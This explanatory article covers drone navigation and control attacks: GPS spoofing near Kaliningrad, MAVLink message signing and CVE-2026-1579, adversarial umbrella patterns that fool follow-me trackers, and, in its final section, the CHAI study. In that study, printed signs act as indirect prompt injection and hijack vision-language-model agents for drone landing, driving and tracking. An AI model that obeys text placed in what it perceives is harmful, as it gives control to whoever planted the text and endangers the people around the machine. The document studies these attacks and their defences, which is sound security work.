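On 26 May Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, told Reuters that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He said their false signals reached as far as 450 kilometres. According to the Reuters report, which the Straits Times carried as *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, he did not explain how the range was measured. According to LB.ua's *У Литві заявили що Росія може підміняти GPS-сигнали до 450 км* (2026), the estimate is based on disruption of ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their positions. An aircraft that accepts a false signal broadcasts the false position, so these broadcasts are a convenient way to map spoofing.

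Alexander Litreev, a cybersecurity specialist, called the regulator's estimates "quite realistic" in The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep*, because a ground transmitter can easily be louder than a satellite. But loudness is only part of the problem. The Earth's curve blocks these signals beyond the horizon, and the distance to the horizon depends on height:

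line of sight in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × (√transmitter height + √receiver height), with heights in metres

The formula gives a 30-metre mast a range of about 450 kilometres to an airliner at 11,000 metres, but only about 80 kilometres to a drone at 200 metres. Lithuania's figure is therefore believable for airliners but a poor guide for drones flying low to avoid radar. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so if false signals diverted the two drones that hit the depot, the signals more likely came from somewhere closer. Litreev mentions Pskov and St Petersburg as other places from which Russia could reach the Baltic states.

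The regulator's count shows that Russia can spoof over a wide area. Kuliešius also said that interference rises sharply during Ukrainian drone attacks, enough to stop the online bus timetables in the port of Klaipėda from working. This suggests that Russia uses the interference as air defence. When defending its ports, Russia has a reason to send drones anywhere else, whether or not it wants them to hit Latvia.

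### What investigators found later

The fullest public finding is about an earlier crash, on 25 March, when a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. News reports in May treated the drone as Ukrainian, but prosecutors closed the case in October without establishing where it came from. The collision and explosion had destroyed too much of the drone, and neither an expert examination nor consultation with Ukrainian specialists could determine its origin, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). The prosecutors found no grounds to believe that anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia, and they can reopen the case if new evidence appears.

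Drones kept straying through the autumn. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* that on 1 September one flew towards the Estonian city of Narva but turned back into Russia before reaching the border, while another entered south-eastern Estonia. On 18 October, a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives blew up in northern Lithuania after arriving from Poland, according to the Lithuanian prime minister in nra.lv's *Lietuva plašāk komentē svētdienas drona incidentu*. The short border between Poland and Lithuania starts at Kaliningrad, so this drone could have passed within range of the transmitters there even at low altitude. Spoofing is therefore more plausible here than at Rēzekne, but being near the transmitters wouldn't prove that they diverted the drone.

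In early November, Latvia's military said that one drone that entered the country's airspace was probably Russian and another was probably Ukrainian. The first flew back into Russia. The second crashed somewhere in Latvia, and searchers had not found it when EconoTimes published *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026).

### Ukraine's own use of false signals

Ukraine also tries to divert drones. In a November 2023 essay for *The Economist*, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander of its armed forces, described Pokrova, a system meant to replace satellite navigation signals with false ones along the front and over much of the country.

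Ukraine's air force supplies most of the figures on what happens to Russian drones, and it counts many of them as "lost", meaning that they disappeared from tracking without anyone shooting them down. After a raid by 188 drones on the night of 25 November 2024, it reported that it had shot down 76, lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare, and seen five leave for Belarus. The air force is a party to the war, and its "lost" category combines drones that were jammed or spoofed with any that failed. The category may also include cheap Russian decoys that crashed when they ran out of fuel. Belarusian Hajun, a monitoring group independent of both armies, recorded dozens of Russian attack drones entering Belarus that autumn. Its records support the claim that large numbers of drones were going astray, but they don't show whether the drones were spoofed or jammed.

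An Italian fighter shot down a drone in Lithuania on 15 September 2026, and the defence minister said its origin could be determined only from the wreckage, according to Kommersant's *Минобороны Италии связало сбитый в Литве дрон с Россией*. A day later, President Gitanas Nausėda said it was most likely a Russian drone bound for Ukraine that Ukrainian electronic warfare had diverted, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026). His account deserves some weight because Lithuania supports Ukraine and had little to gain from blaming Ukrainian defences. But "electronic warfare" could mean jamming or spoofing, and he gave no radio evidence for either.

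### Iran and the RQ-170

The most famous claim of this kind dates from December 2011, when Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone, and showed a largely intact aircraft on television. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over the west of the country. American officials later told reporters anonymously that it had been on a CIA mission, and they blamed a malfunction. President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for the aircraft back.

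The spoofing claim comes mainly from one unnamed Iranian engineer, whom Scott Peterson and Payam Faramarzi interviewed for the *Christian Science Monitor* that month. He said that Iran jammed the drone's command link, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran while its navigation placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the two landing sites differed in height by a few metres.

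A fail-safe that flies a drone home by satellite navigation does have the weakness the story describes, but the story is harder to believe of this aircraft. American military receivers can use the encrypted GPS signal, so the attackers would have had to block it and rely on the drone accepting the open one instead. They would also have had to overcome its motion sensors. Precise control, which the Texas team found so hard, depends on tracking the target, and an aircraft built to evade radar is especially difficult to track.

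None of this rules the claim out. The drone's designers may have let it fall back on the open signal, and a patient attacker may have needed less precision than the Texas team expected. The American account is also incomplete, since a malfunction explains why operators lost control but not how the aircraft came down in such good condition. Iran's later copies of the drone prove only that it had the aircraft, which nobody disputes. Flight data could settle the question, but neither government has released any that outsiders can verify.

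### Telling the causes apart

A spoofed drone and a jammed one can look the same from the ground. A jammed drone with cheap motion sensors may not correct properly for the wind, and an uncorrected crosswind of 10 metres a second carries it 36 kilometres sideways in an hour, nearly the distance from the Russian border to Rēzekne. A faulty receiver or a wrongly entered route can also take a drone into another country.

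Records from inside the drone and from other receivers nearby would separate most of these causes:

| Cause | Drone's satellite receiver | Drone's motion sensors | Other receivers nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise rises and the position disappears | Continue alone, with a growing error | Also lose their position |
| Spoofing | Reports a position, perhaps after a short loss; signal strength or clock error may jump | Record movements that do not match that position | May report false positions, often the same one |
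| Receiver fault | Errors or gaps without a rise in noise | Disagree with the receiver | Work normally |
| Wrong route or mistaken target | Reports the true position | Agree with the receiver | Work normally |

Investigators need the receiver's raw measurements and the motion-sensor readings, both timestamped, not just a log of reported positions. An attack drone's explosion usually destroys this data unless the drone has already sent it to its operator.

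Ground-based radio recordings could fill part of the gap. Two or more stations that measure the direction of a false signal can locate its transmitter. Aircraft broadcasts help show when spoofing was under way, but an airliner at 11,000 metres may receive a signal that never reaches a drone far below it. The source may also be in space. A study described in LRT's *Naujas tyrimas rodo, kad nuo 2019 m. GPS trikdžius Europoje lemia Rusijos* (2026) suggests that Russian satellites may have caused dozens of brief GPS disruptions across Europe since 2019.

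Showing that someone chose a drone's destination would take still more evidence. A transmitter that broadcasts one false position to a whole region pushes each drone in a direction that depends on its route. A false position to the east can push a drone flying north along Russia's western border west into Latvia or Estonia, even if no one chose where it would come down. Steering it to a particular depot takes constant adjustment, so recordings in which the false position changed in response to one drone's movements would be strong evidence that someone chose the target. The transmitter's logs could provide the same evidence. No government has published such recordings or logs for any of the Baltic cases.

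## How can a stranger take over a drone's command link?

A stranger takes over a drone's command link by getting the drone to accept orders its operator did not send. Drones running either of the two main open-source autopilots accept any correctly formatted order by default, so the attacker mainly needs to reach the link.

### From the controller to the motors

A pilot commands a drone from a computer called the ground station, which can be a tablet. When the pilot taps "return home", the ground station's software creates a short digital message containing the order and an identifier for the sender, and a radio transmits it. A receiver on the drone passes the message to the autopilot, the software that flies the aircraft. The autopilot plans a route home and sets the speed of each motor to follow it.

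The drone needs to check who sent a message before the autopilot acts on it. The radio can discard traffic from unknown transmitters, or the autopilot can discard messages that lack a valid code. The sender's identifier doesn't prove who sent the message, because anyone can copy it. Once the autopilot accepts an order, no later step checks where it came from, so a thief's order to descend reaches the motors just as the pilot's would.

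A drone usually has several such entry points. ArduPilot's *Security*, guidance from an open-source autopilot project, lists the receiver for the pilot's hand controller separately from the ports for ground stations, the USB socket and the memory card. The autopilot trusts all of them by default, so an operator who secures the ground station's connection may still leave the hand controller's link open.

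### Listening, replaying, forging and displacing

Someone who listens in on the link can learn the drone's position, destination and commands. Sharifi and colleagues note that drones often send their video unencrypted too. Listening in doesn't give an attacker control of the drone, but it can supply information needed to hijack it.

An attacker can replay a genuine command by recording it and transmitting it again later, without having to understand it. Forging a new command requires knowing the message format. Either method can steer a drone for a moment, but the pilot can usually override a single false command. To seize the drone fully, the attacker must displace the pilot, so that the drone responds only to the attacker's commands.

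Three protections defend against different attacks. Encryption scrambles messages so only someone with the key can read them. Signing attaches a code computed with the key to each message. A counter gives every message a higher number than the last, so the drone can reject old ones.

| Attack | Encryption alone | Signing alone | Signing with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening in | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
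| Replaying an old order | No effect, as the recording is already correctly encrypted | No effect, as the recording is already correctly signed | Prevents it |
| Forging a new order | Unreliable | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Displacing the pilot | Unreliable | Keeps the attacker from giving orders, but not from jamming the pilot | Keeps the attacker from giving orders, but not from jamming the pilot |

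Encryption alone does not reliably prevent forgery, because some forms let an attacker alter a scrambled message without being able to read it. Engineers therefore prefer authenticated encryption, which also detects any change to the message.

### The police drone of 2016

Nils Rodday, a security researcher who had studied the subject for his master's thesis at the University of Twente, gave the best-known demonstration of these weaknesses. In March 2016 he told the RSA security conference in San Francisco how he could take over a type of quadcopter that police forces used and that cost around $30,000. He did not name the maker, which had lent him the drone on that condition.

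A tablet sent the pilot's orders by Wi-Fi to a box on the ground, which relayed them to the drone over a longer-range radio. As Sharifi and colleagues recount, the Wi-Fi used WEP, an early encryption scheme that attackers can easily break. The longer-range radio used no encryption. Rodday could insert himself between the box and the drone and pass on the pilot's orders, alter them or replace them with his own. He said the attack would work from more than a kilometre away.

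Current Wi-Fi equipment uses much stronger encryption than WEP, so that part of the demonstration is mostly outdated. The other fault is more relevant today. The radio chip in Rodday's drone could encrypt its traffic, but the maker had left encryption off to avoid delaying the pilot's commands. Ten years later, a dispute over a widely used drone protocol again concerned a protection that existed but was switched off.

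### How MAVLink signs an order

MAVLink is an open format for messages between drones and ground stations. PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, use it, and manufacturers build commercial drones around them. The format is public, so an attacker does not have to work out how to write a command.

Version 2 of MAVLink offers signing as an option. The drone and the ground station hold the same secret key, and the sender computes a signature for each message. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives a formula that amounts to this:

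signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + message + timestamp)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length number. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the number to the input, and even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different number. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the results differ. Without the key, an attacker has a one in 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) chance of getting a valid signature with each guess. At a thousand guesses a second, finding one would take almost 9,000 years on average.

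According to MAVLink's guide, operators can generate the key at random or derive it from a typed phrase. A short phrase is a poor choice because it may make the key easier to guess. Someone who has recorded signed messages can take their time testing likely phrases on another computer.

The timestamp serves as a counter. It has to rise with every message, and the drone rejects a message whose timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link. It also rejects any message whose timestamp is more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. This makes a recording useless almost immediately, provided that the drone's clock is correct.

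After a restart, a drone may accept an order that someone recorded on an earlier flight. MAVLink's guide recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute. But according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot saves it only when someone sets a key or shuts the drone down properly, and most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The drone may then start with a timestamp from months ago, and it could accept the recorded order until it gets the correct time from satellites or from a newer signed message. For this reason, the *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice, also tells operators to preserve timestamps across restarts.

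### What a valid signature leaves open

A MAVLink signature proves that a message came from a device with the key, but not which device. The ground station, the drone's camera and any extra onboard computer may all hold the same key, and each can then sign any order in another device's name. Signing also doesn't limit which commands a device can send, so a camera that needs the key to report its status can also order the drone to land.

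The key is stored on a memory card in the drone, where anyone who picks up the aircraft can read it. If an operator uses one key for a whole fleet, anyone who gets hold of one crashed or stolen drone has the key to all the others. Giving each drone its own key prevents this, but PX4 can't replace keys automatically, so someone has to install and update every one by hand.

PX4 also accepts a few kinds of unsigned messages because some equipment that sends them cannot sign. These include announcements that a device is present and reports on the state of the radio. PX4 accepts unsigned warnings of nearby aircraft too, but only on a connection set up for a traffic receiver. Otherwise, anyone on the link could report fake aircraft for the drone to avoid, and might divert it without sending it a command.

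Anyone in range can still read signed messages. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* recommends either signing messages or protecting the whole connection underneath MAVLink with an encrypted radio or a virtual private network. Operators can do both. The second method has the advantage of using standard cryptography that outside experts have reviewed. PX4 acknowledges that reviewers audited the signing protocol when it was drafted, but that nobody has audited PX4's own implementation. OWASP recommends the security features in PX4 and ArduPilot as thoroughly tested, which is a weaker assurance than an audit.

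### A severity of 9.8 for a default setting

On 31 March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a warning about unsigned MAVLink in PX4, a problem that Dolev Aviv of the aviation security company Cyviation had reported. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2026-1579, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, or 9.3 on a newer version of the scale. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), describes a drone that accepts any message from anyone who can reach its MAVLink interface, unless the operator has turned signing on.

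Besides flying the drone, those messages can open a shell, a text interface for running commands on the drone's computer. According to PX4's guidance, an attacker on an unsecured link could also delete files, replace the planned mission or stop the flight in mid-air.

The score measures how much harm an attacker could do, and how easily, after reaching the interface, not how many drones are reachable. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) limits its warning to attackers "with access to the MAVLink interface". If the drone uses an open radio link, that means someone nearby with compatible equipment. If the link runs over a badly configured mobile or office network, the attacker could be in another country. If the radio uses strong authenticated encryption, a stranger would have to defeat it before they could exploit unsigned MAVLink.

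CISA's assessment in the catalogue entry recorded no exploitation at publication. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-1579*, a page that tracks the flaw, listed no evidence of exploitation or public attack code at the end of October. It warned that this lack of evidence did not show safety. Drone operators rarely publish their logs, so an attack could easily go unrecorded. DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns* also found no confirmed case. Its account of full control "mid-flight" describes what the open interface permits, and comes from the company that found the flaw and sells protection against such flaws.

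The entry lists only one affected version, the simulator build of v1.16.0, which is too narrow to show who is at risk. According to PX4's guidance, MAVLink messages are unauthenticated by default, so operators of later versions also need to check whether message signing is on.

### Who should secure the link?

PX4's maintainers say the open default is intentional, because developers need to connect simulators, test equipment and new ground stations quickly. They hold the companies that build finished drones responsible for securing them. Four months before the warning, PX4 (2025) published notes from a developers' call in which a participant assumed that an attacker on the MAVLink channel had already won. According to the notes, the problem is usually solved in the radio or network, but "defense in depth should be considered".

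The PX4 project was slow to add message signing to its autopilot. In *Message Signing In PX4*, a thread on the project's forum, John asked whether the developers intended to add it and said they had accepted none of the past proposals, one of which had been open since 2021. The person who replied advised him to encrypt the connection instead.

ArduPilot's guidance also ends the project's responsibility where the radio or cable begins. Under that guidance, reports of harmful messages from a ground station are generally not valid security reports, because a ground station is supposed to be able to switch off the motors in flight or fly the drone into a hillside. By that standard, CVE-2026-1579 describes an unsecured installation rather than a bug.

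Another reason for leaving signing off is that keys are difficult to set up. A public download cannot include a secret key, because everybody would have it, so someone has to create a key for each drone and put it on every device that talks to that drone. A mistake locks the operator out, and PX4 deliberately offers no way to recover over the link, because an attacker could use it too.

For these reasons, the autopilot's developers cannot fully secure the link themselves, but the default is still unsafe in a product because a manufacturer can forget a setting that doesn't affect how the drone flies. An autopilot could block takeoff over an unsecured link unless someone had explicitly chosen to allow it. This would keep the convenience for developers and make the omission visible. CISA's warning has a similar effect, because a manufacturer can no longer easily claim not to have known.

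### Changes since the warning

PX4 version 1.18, which was in beta testing in August 2026, reworks signing, according to its release notes. Signing turns on only when the memory card holds a valid key, and it then applies to every MAVLink link, including USB. The rework makes signing easier to use correctly, but a drone without a key still accepts unsigned orders, which is the default criticised in March.

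Version 1.18 also changes how an operator installs the first key. Earlier versions accepted it only over a USB cable, but this one accepts it over any link, as long as the motors are not armed for flight. The drone cannot require a signature at that stage because it has no key to check one with. A stranger who reaches an unprotected drone on the ground could therefore install a key before the owner does and lock out the owner's ground station. PX4 tells operators to install a key over a trusted connection before the drone first uses an untrusted one. A locked-out owner can regain control by removing the key from the drone's memory card, which requires having the drone in hand.

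Once the drone has a key, only a message signed with that key can change it. The drone also rejects all key changes while armed, so an attacker can't displace a pilot during a flight by replacing the key.

### Through the ground station

Signing and encryption protect the command link only if the operator controls the devices that hold the keys. An attacker who gets into the ground station does not need to break either one, because the station will sign false orders and the drone will accept them as real.

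One way in is through the drone itself. The ground station has to interpret whatever the drone sends, so if its software has a suitable flaw, messages from a compromised drone could make it run the attacker's code. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, summarises a talk in which the security researcher Nick Aleks proposes infecting one drone and using the trust between it and the other machines to reach the control station or the rest of the group. Laskov does not report any such attack outside research.

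ArduPilot's guidance advises caution when connecting to a drone of unknown origin. A police officer who plugs a captured drone into the laptop that runs the force's own drones would be taking this risk. The guidance also notes that ground-station software can install new autopilot code, run add-on scripts and forward a drone's connection to other people, each of which adds to the machines the operator has to trust. It tells operators to keep the software up to date and the computer free of malware. Using a separate computer for unfamiliar drones would also keep an infected drone away from the keys.

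### Through the maker's servers

Many connected machines receive commands through their manufacturer's servers. The owner's phone sends a request to the server, which passes it to the machine. A fault in the server can let an attacker anywhere reach every machine the company has sold.

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, had a fault of this kind in its Romo robot vacuum cleaners. The Verge reported in February 2026 that Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his own Romo with a games controller and found that DJI's servers gave him access to roughly 7,000 Romos around the world. He could control them and see through their cameras. He showed The Verge's journalists what he could reach, including a vacuum one of them was testing. DJI attributed the problem to a faulty permission check on its servers and said that two updates, on 8 and 10 February, had fixed it.

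Azdoufal had logged in as the real owner of one vacuum, so authentication had worked, but the server did not check whether he was entitled to access the others. Encryption between each vacuum and the server made no difference, because the server itself gave him the access. The server was a confused deputy, using DJI's power over the whole fleet on behalf of someone with a right to only one machine.

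The report did not show that the fault extended to DJI's drones. The nearest known case for those is a less serious flaw that the security company Check Point described in 2018, after it had been repaired. An attacker could have used it to enter DJI customers' accounts and see flight records, photographs and, for companies using DJI's fleet-management service, a live view from the camera. Check Point did not demonstrate control of a drone in flight. But operators increasingly keep drones in remote docks and send them out over the internet, and for those drones a server's permission checks are part of the command link.

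### When the authorities take over a drone

Police and security agencies sometimes use the same weaknesses to remove a drone from a stadium or an airport. A takeover lets them choose where the drone lands, whereas a jammed drone lands wherever its fail-safe takes it. Commercial systems such as EnforceAir, from the Israeli company D-Fend Solutions, detect the radio signals of known drone models, identify the drone and then send it commands that replace its pilot's.

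A takeover works only if the drone's link lets an outsider in, whether through missing authentication, a weak pairing process or some other flaw in that model's radio protocol. Makers of takeover equipment have to study each protocol in advance and keep up with updates. Properly signed or encrypted commands would defeat a takeover that depended on forging them. A manufacturer that fixes its link protects honest customers from criminals but also stops the police from using the flaw.

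In the United States, taking over another person's drone without authority can break federal laws on interfering with aircraft and accessing computers. Congress has exempted the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security for particular protective tasks. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extended the exemption to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison authorities. Their officers must complete federal training, use approved equipment and act only against threats to the kinds of places and events the law covers. An airport's owner or a private security company does not gain the power just because it is under threat, and has to rely on an authorised agency.

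A drone following a preprogrammed route may not need a command link. If its owner has switched the receiver off, it can't receive commands from anyone, including the owner. False satellite signals might still divert it if it navigates by satellite.

The pilot of a fibre-guided drone sends orders and receives video through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone as it flies. Both sides have used these drones widely in the war in Ukraine. The drones have no radio link to jam, overhear or imitate, and detectors that search for such links miss them. Defenders have to find the drones by radar, sound or sight, then bring them down or cut the fibre.

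## How can what a drone's camera sees make it follow someone else?

A stranger can make a drone follow or approach the wrong thing by putting something misleading in front of its camera. Securing the command link does not prevent this.

A printed pattern can mislead a drone by corrupting a measurement, such as how large a person appears in the picture. The flight software then calculates correctly from a wrong number, much as it does with a false satellite position. Written words affect only drones that use a vision-language model to interpret what they see. The model reads the words accurately but treats them as an order or as a fact about the scene. A second sensor can expose a wrong measurement, but it often can't show whether the words on a sign are true or whether the person who wrote them has the right to give the drone orders.

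### How a drone keeps its distance

Many camera drones can follow a person without a pilot. Police forces, border agencies and people filming themselves use this feature. The user selects a person on the screen, and a program called a tracker looks for that person in each new frame. It returns a box around the person and a confidence score. The flight software turns the drone to keep the box in the middle of the picture. It controls distance by flying the drone forward or backward to keep the box the same size, which *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) calls the most widely adopted method.

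It works because an object looks smaller the farther away it is:

size in the picture = focal length × true size ÷ distance

Suppose a drone is meant to stay at a distance *D*, and something makes the tracker report *k* times the person's true size in the picture. If *k* is less than 1, the person seems to have moved away, so the drone flies forward until the box is back to its original size. It stops at the distance *d* where

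*k* × focal length × true size ÷ *d* = focal length × true size ÷ *D*

The focal length and true size cancel, leaving *d* = *k* × *D*. If *k* is 0.4, a drone meant to stay 10 metres away settles at 4 metres.

This idealised illustration assumes that *k* stays constant, the person stands still and the drone has no other way of judging distance. It also treats *k* as a ratio of lengths, such as the heights of two boxes. A box with 40% of the true area has about 63% of the true height, so the drone would come only as close as 6.3 metres.

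### An umbrella that shrinks its owner

Xie and colleagues used an umbrella printed with a pattern to make the tracker report a smaller size for the person being followed. That person opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, hiding at least their upper body. The tracker then mistakes a small part of the pattern for the person, with high confidence. The flight software responds as if the person were walking away and moves the drone closer.

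Earlier attacks on trackers used television screens, projectors and printed sheets of paper. These are hard to use outdoors against a drone, because a projector needs dim light and a nearby flat surface, and paper is barely visible from the air. Many of the attacks also aimed only to make the tracker lose its target, which the operator can fix by selecting the person again. An attacker who instead brings the drone within reach can catch it with a net gun or knock it down.

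If *k* is constant, the drone stops partway. To bring it from 12 metres to half a metre, the tracker would have to report about 4% of the person's true size from the start. Xie and colleagues instead designed patterns that make the box shrink further as the drone approaches and its camera picks up finer detail. The drone keeps moving forward as long as *k* is smaller than its current distance from the person divided by its intended distance, so if *k* falls quickly enough, the box never reaches the size at which the drone would stop.

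### Tests with full knowledge of the tracker

The researchers first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, which ran trackers whose workings they knew completely. These were closed-loop tests, meaning each movement of the drone changed what its camera saw next. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone along the ground instead of flying it, moving it towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size.

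The researchers started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and measured whether the drone ended up close enough for three kinds of attack. A net gun worked within 9 metres, an earlier attack that used projected light to deceive a drone's paired cameras worked within 6 metres, and hitting the drone with the umbrella worked within half a metre. Umbrellas with the progressive design brought the drone within all three ranges in every test, against both trackers they were made for. Umbrellas without it almost always brought the drone within 9 and 6 metres, but never within half a metre.

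The nine-metre result is less impressive than it seems because the shortest tests started closer than that. The half-metre result is stronger evidence because it shows that the tracker's mistake can last all the way to the umbrella. But a person carrying a drone does not reproduce wind, momentum or an automatic stop, and the tests used the same person and place as the videos the researchers had used to develop the patterns. The 100% figure therefore shows that the attack can fool the tracker continuously, but it does not show that the attack would always bring down a flying drone.

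### Tests on drones from the shop

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones without knowing how their trackers worked. Each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 8 of 10 |

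In one Mini 4 Pro flight, the remote control's display showed the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella as the drone flew forward at 5 metres a second and descended at 2.5. The researchers also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after drawing it closer. Drawing the drone in counts as steering on the scale of control set out earlier. An attacker who nets the drone can examine its hardware and perhaps find out who was flying it, but does not gain its command link.

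A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten repeated tests, so hiding the person was not enough. Only one of the printed patterns worked on the drones, and it did not have the progressive design, so the commercial drone crashes and the perfect laboratory results came from different patterns. When the researchers tested patterns on trackers they weren't made for, the progressive ones did worse than the simpler ones. An attacker can use the more powerful progressive design if they know which tracker the drone uses, but may otherwise have to try several umbrellas.

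Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack checks on the tracker that the Mini 4 Pro has, but could not see the software to confirm this. The lighter drones also started only 2 metres away, which left them much less room to recover. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing, so later software may behave differently.

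### Distance, angle and unfamiliar people

The researchers designed the attack for drones that follow a person from up to 20 metres away, which they describe as the usual limit for consumer models. They used a phone to film umbrellas from different distances and ran the trackers on the footage. The patterns worked well up to 20 metres, and some still had an effect at 30 or 40.

We can't infer much from these distances about more specialised police drones. Xie and colleagues mention one type whose powerful zoom lets it follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away. A better camera might see the pattern clearly from much farther away, but someone who doesn't know the drone is there can't aim an umbrella at it. In simulation, the attack still worked with aiming errors of about 10 degrees but was much weaker at 30.

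An attacker also needs a pattern that works with people and places not used to make it. Xie and colleagues tested this on recorded video with a score that averages success over many thresholds for the size of the box and the tracker's confidence. The score is useful for comparing patterns, but it isn't the chance of catching a drone. The progressive patterns averaged 53.6% with familiar people and places, 61.8% when only the places were new, 56.6% when only the people were new, and 34.0% when both were new. In that last case, printing a photograph of the person on the umbrella scored only 12.6%.

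Bystanders probably wouldn't stop the attack. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, 79% did not consider it abnormal to use an umbrella on a dry day. Only ten people picked the researchers' umbrella as the most suspicious of the nine they were shown. Someone being followed by a drone may also have good reason to use the patterned umbrella, for example to stop a stalker, but a suspect could use the same pattern to capture a police drone.

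### Defences that rely on the same camera

Xie and colleagues tested the umbrella against three existing defences. Each checks for behaviour that is odd for a real person or a normal flight.

PercepGuard checks how the box has changed over the last ten frames and raises an alarm if the changes do not look like those of a pedestrian's box. It raised alarms for 60.7% of attacks that used the ordinary patterns. The researchers then designed new patterns to evade this check, and the rate fell to 2.8%.

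VOGUES compares the tracker's result with those of two other programs, one that detects people and one that estimates their pose. Adapting the patterns reduced its alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella set off the alarm more often, 66.3% of the time, so a drone that stopped at every alarm would have trouble following someone carrying one.

VisionGuard checks the drone's movements for sudden changes. In simulation, it missed the attack at every threshold the researchers tried, because the tracker's box changes smoothly and so the drone approaches smoothly too. Some of those thresholds were sensitive enough to cause false alarms during normal tracking.

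Patterns adapted to the checks generally lost less than 10 percentage points of effectiveness in the digital tests. The checks may therefore catch an attacker who has not prepared for them, but they offer little protection against one who has. They all rely on the camera's images or on the movements those images cause, and the attacker controls part of what the camera sees.

Xie and colleagues also discuss defences they did not test. One trains a program on hostile images, and another mathematically guarantees that a small patch cannot change the program's result. They knew of no version of either for this kind of tracker. Altering the picture before it reaches the tracker works poorly against patterns designed to keep working when the light and angle change. Another method, made specifically for trackers, cleans up each frame but takes too long for a drone that has to react in real time.

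A measurement that does not depend on the person's apparent size would be more useful. A rangefinder can provide one directly. On level ground, a drone can also estimate the distance from its height and the angle at which the camera looks down:

distance = height above the person ÷ sine of the angle below the horizon

A drone 5 metres above someone, looking down at them at 30 degrees, is 10 metres away. If this distance falls while the box shrinks as though the person were leaving, that is a reason for the drone to stop and keep its distance. Changing only the size of the box would not alter the distance estimate, but the estimate becomes unreliable on a slope or when the camera points almost level, and Xie and colleagues did not test it.

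### When the drone can read

Unlike an ordinary tracker, which processes a sign only as shapes and colours, a vision-language model can read it. This is useful when a drone has to avoid a closed road or recognise a vehicle by its markings, but it also makes a misleading sign a form of indirect prompt injection.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) tested such signs on three research agents that use a vision-language model to make decisions. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", and embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. One agent chose a rooftop for a drone's emergency landing. Another, DriveLM, chose actions for a self-driving car. The third, CloudTrack, searched a drone's video for a vehicle that matched a written description.

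The attacker Burbano and colleagues describe can place a sign or a screen where the camera will see it but cannot touch the machine or break into its software. They call the attack black-box because the attacker can only send test images to the same model and see its answers. But the attacker also knows the task and the system prompt, which they say companies often disclose in documentation or leak in other ways. This is a considerable advantage over a passer-by, who would usually know much less, because the attacker can choose words that fit the exact question the model has to answer.

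The researchers looked for signs that would work from many viewpoints, since an attacker can't know which frame the drone will use. A language model suggested wordings and learned from the ones that failed. A separate search then chose the colours. The researchers counted a sign as successful on an image if the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

### How often the signs worked

The introduction to *CHAI* reports best success rates of 95.5% in aerial tracking, 81.8% in driving, 72.8% in simulated drone landing and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. The aerial tracking figure is higher than the detailed results support, which are 92.0% with one model and 92.5% with the other. The slides for a later conference talk, also titled *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), give a best rate of 92% too.

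The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5. They compared results on the images they used to design the signs with results on new images, and measured how often the agents gave the attacker's answer when no sign was present.

| Task | Model | No sign, new images | Sign, design images | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
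| Rooftop landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Search for a police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Search for a police car | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

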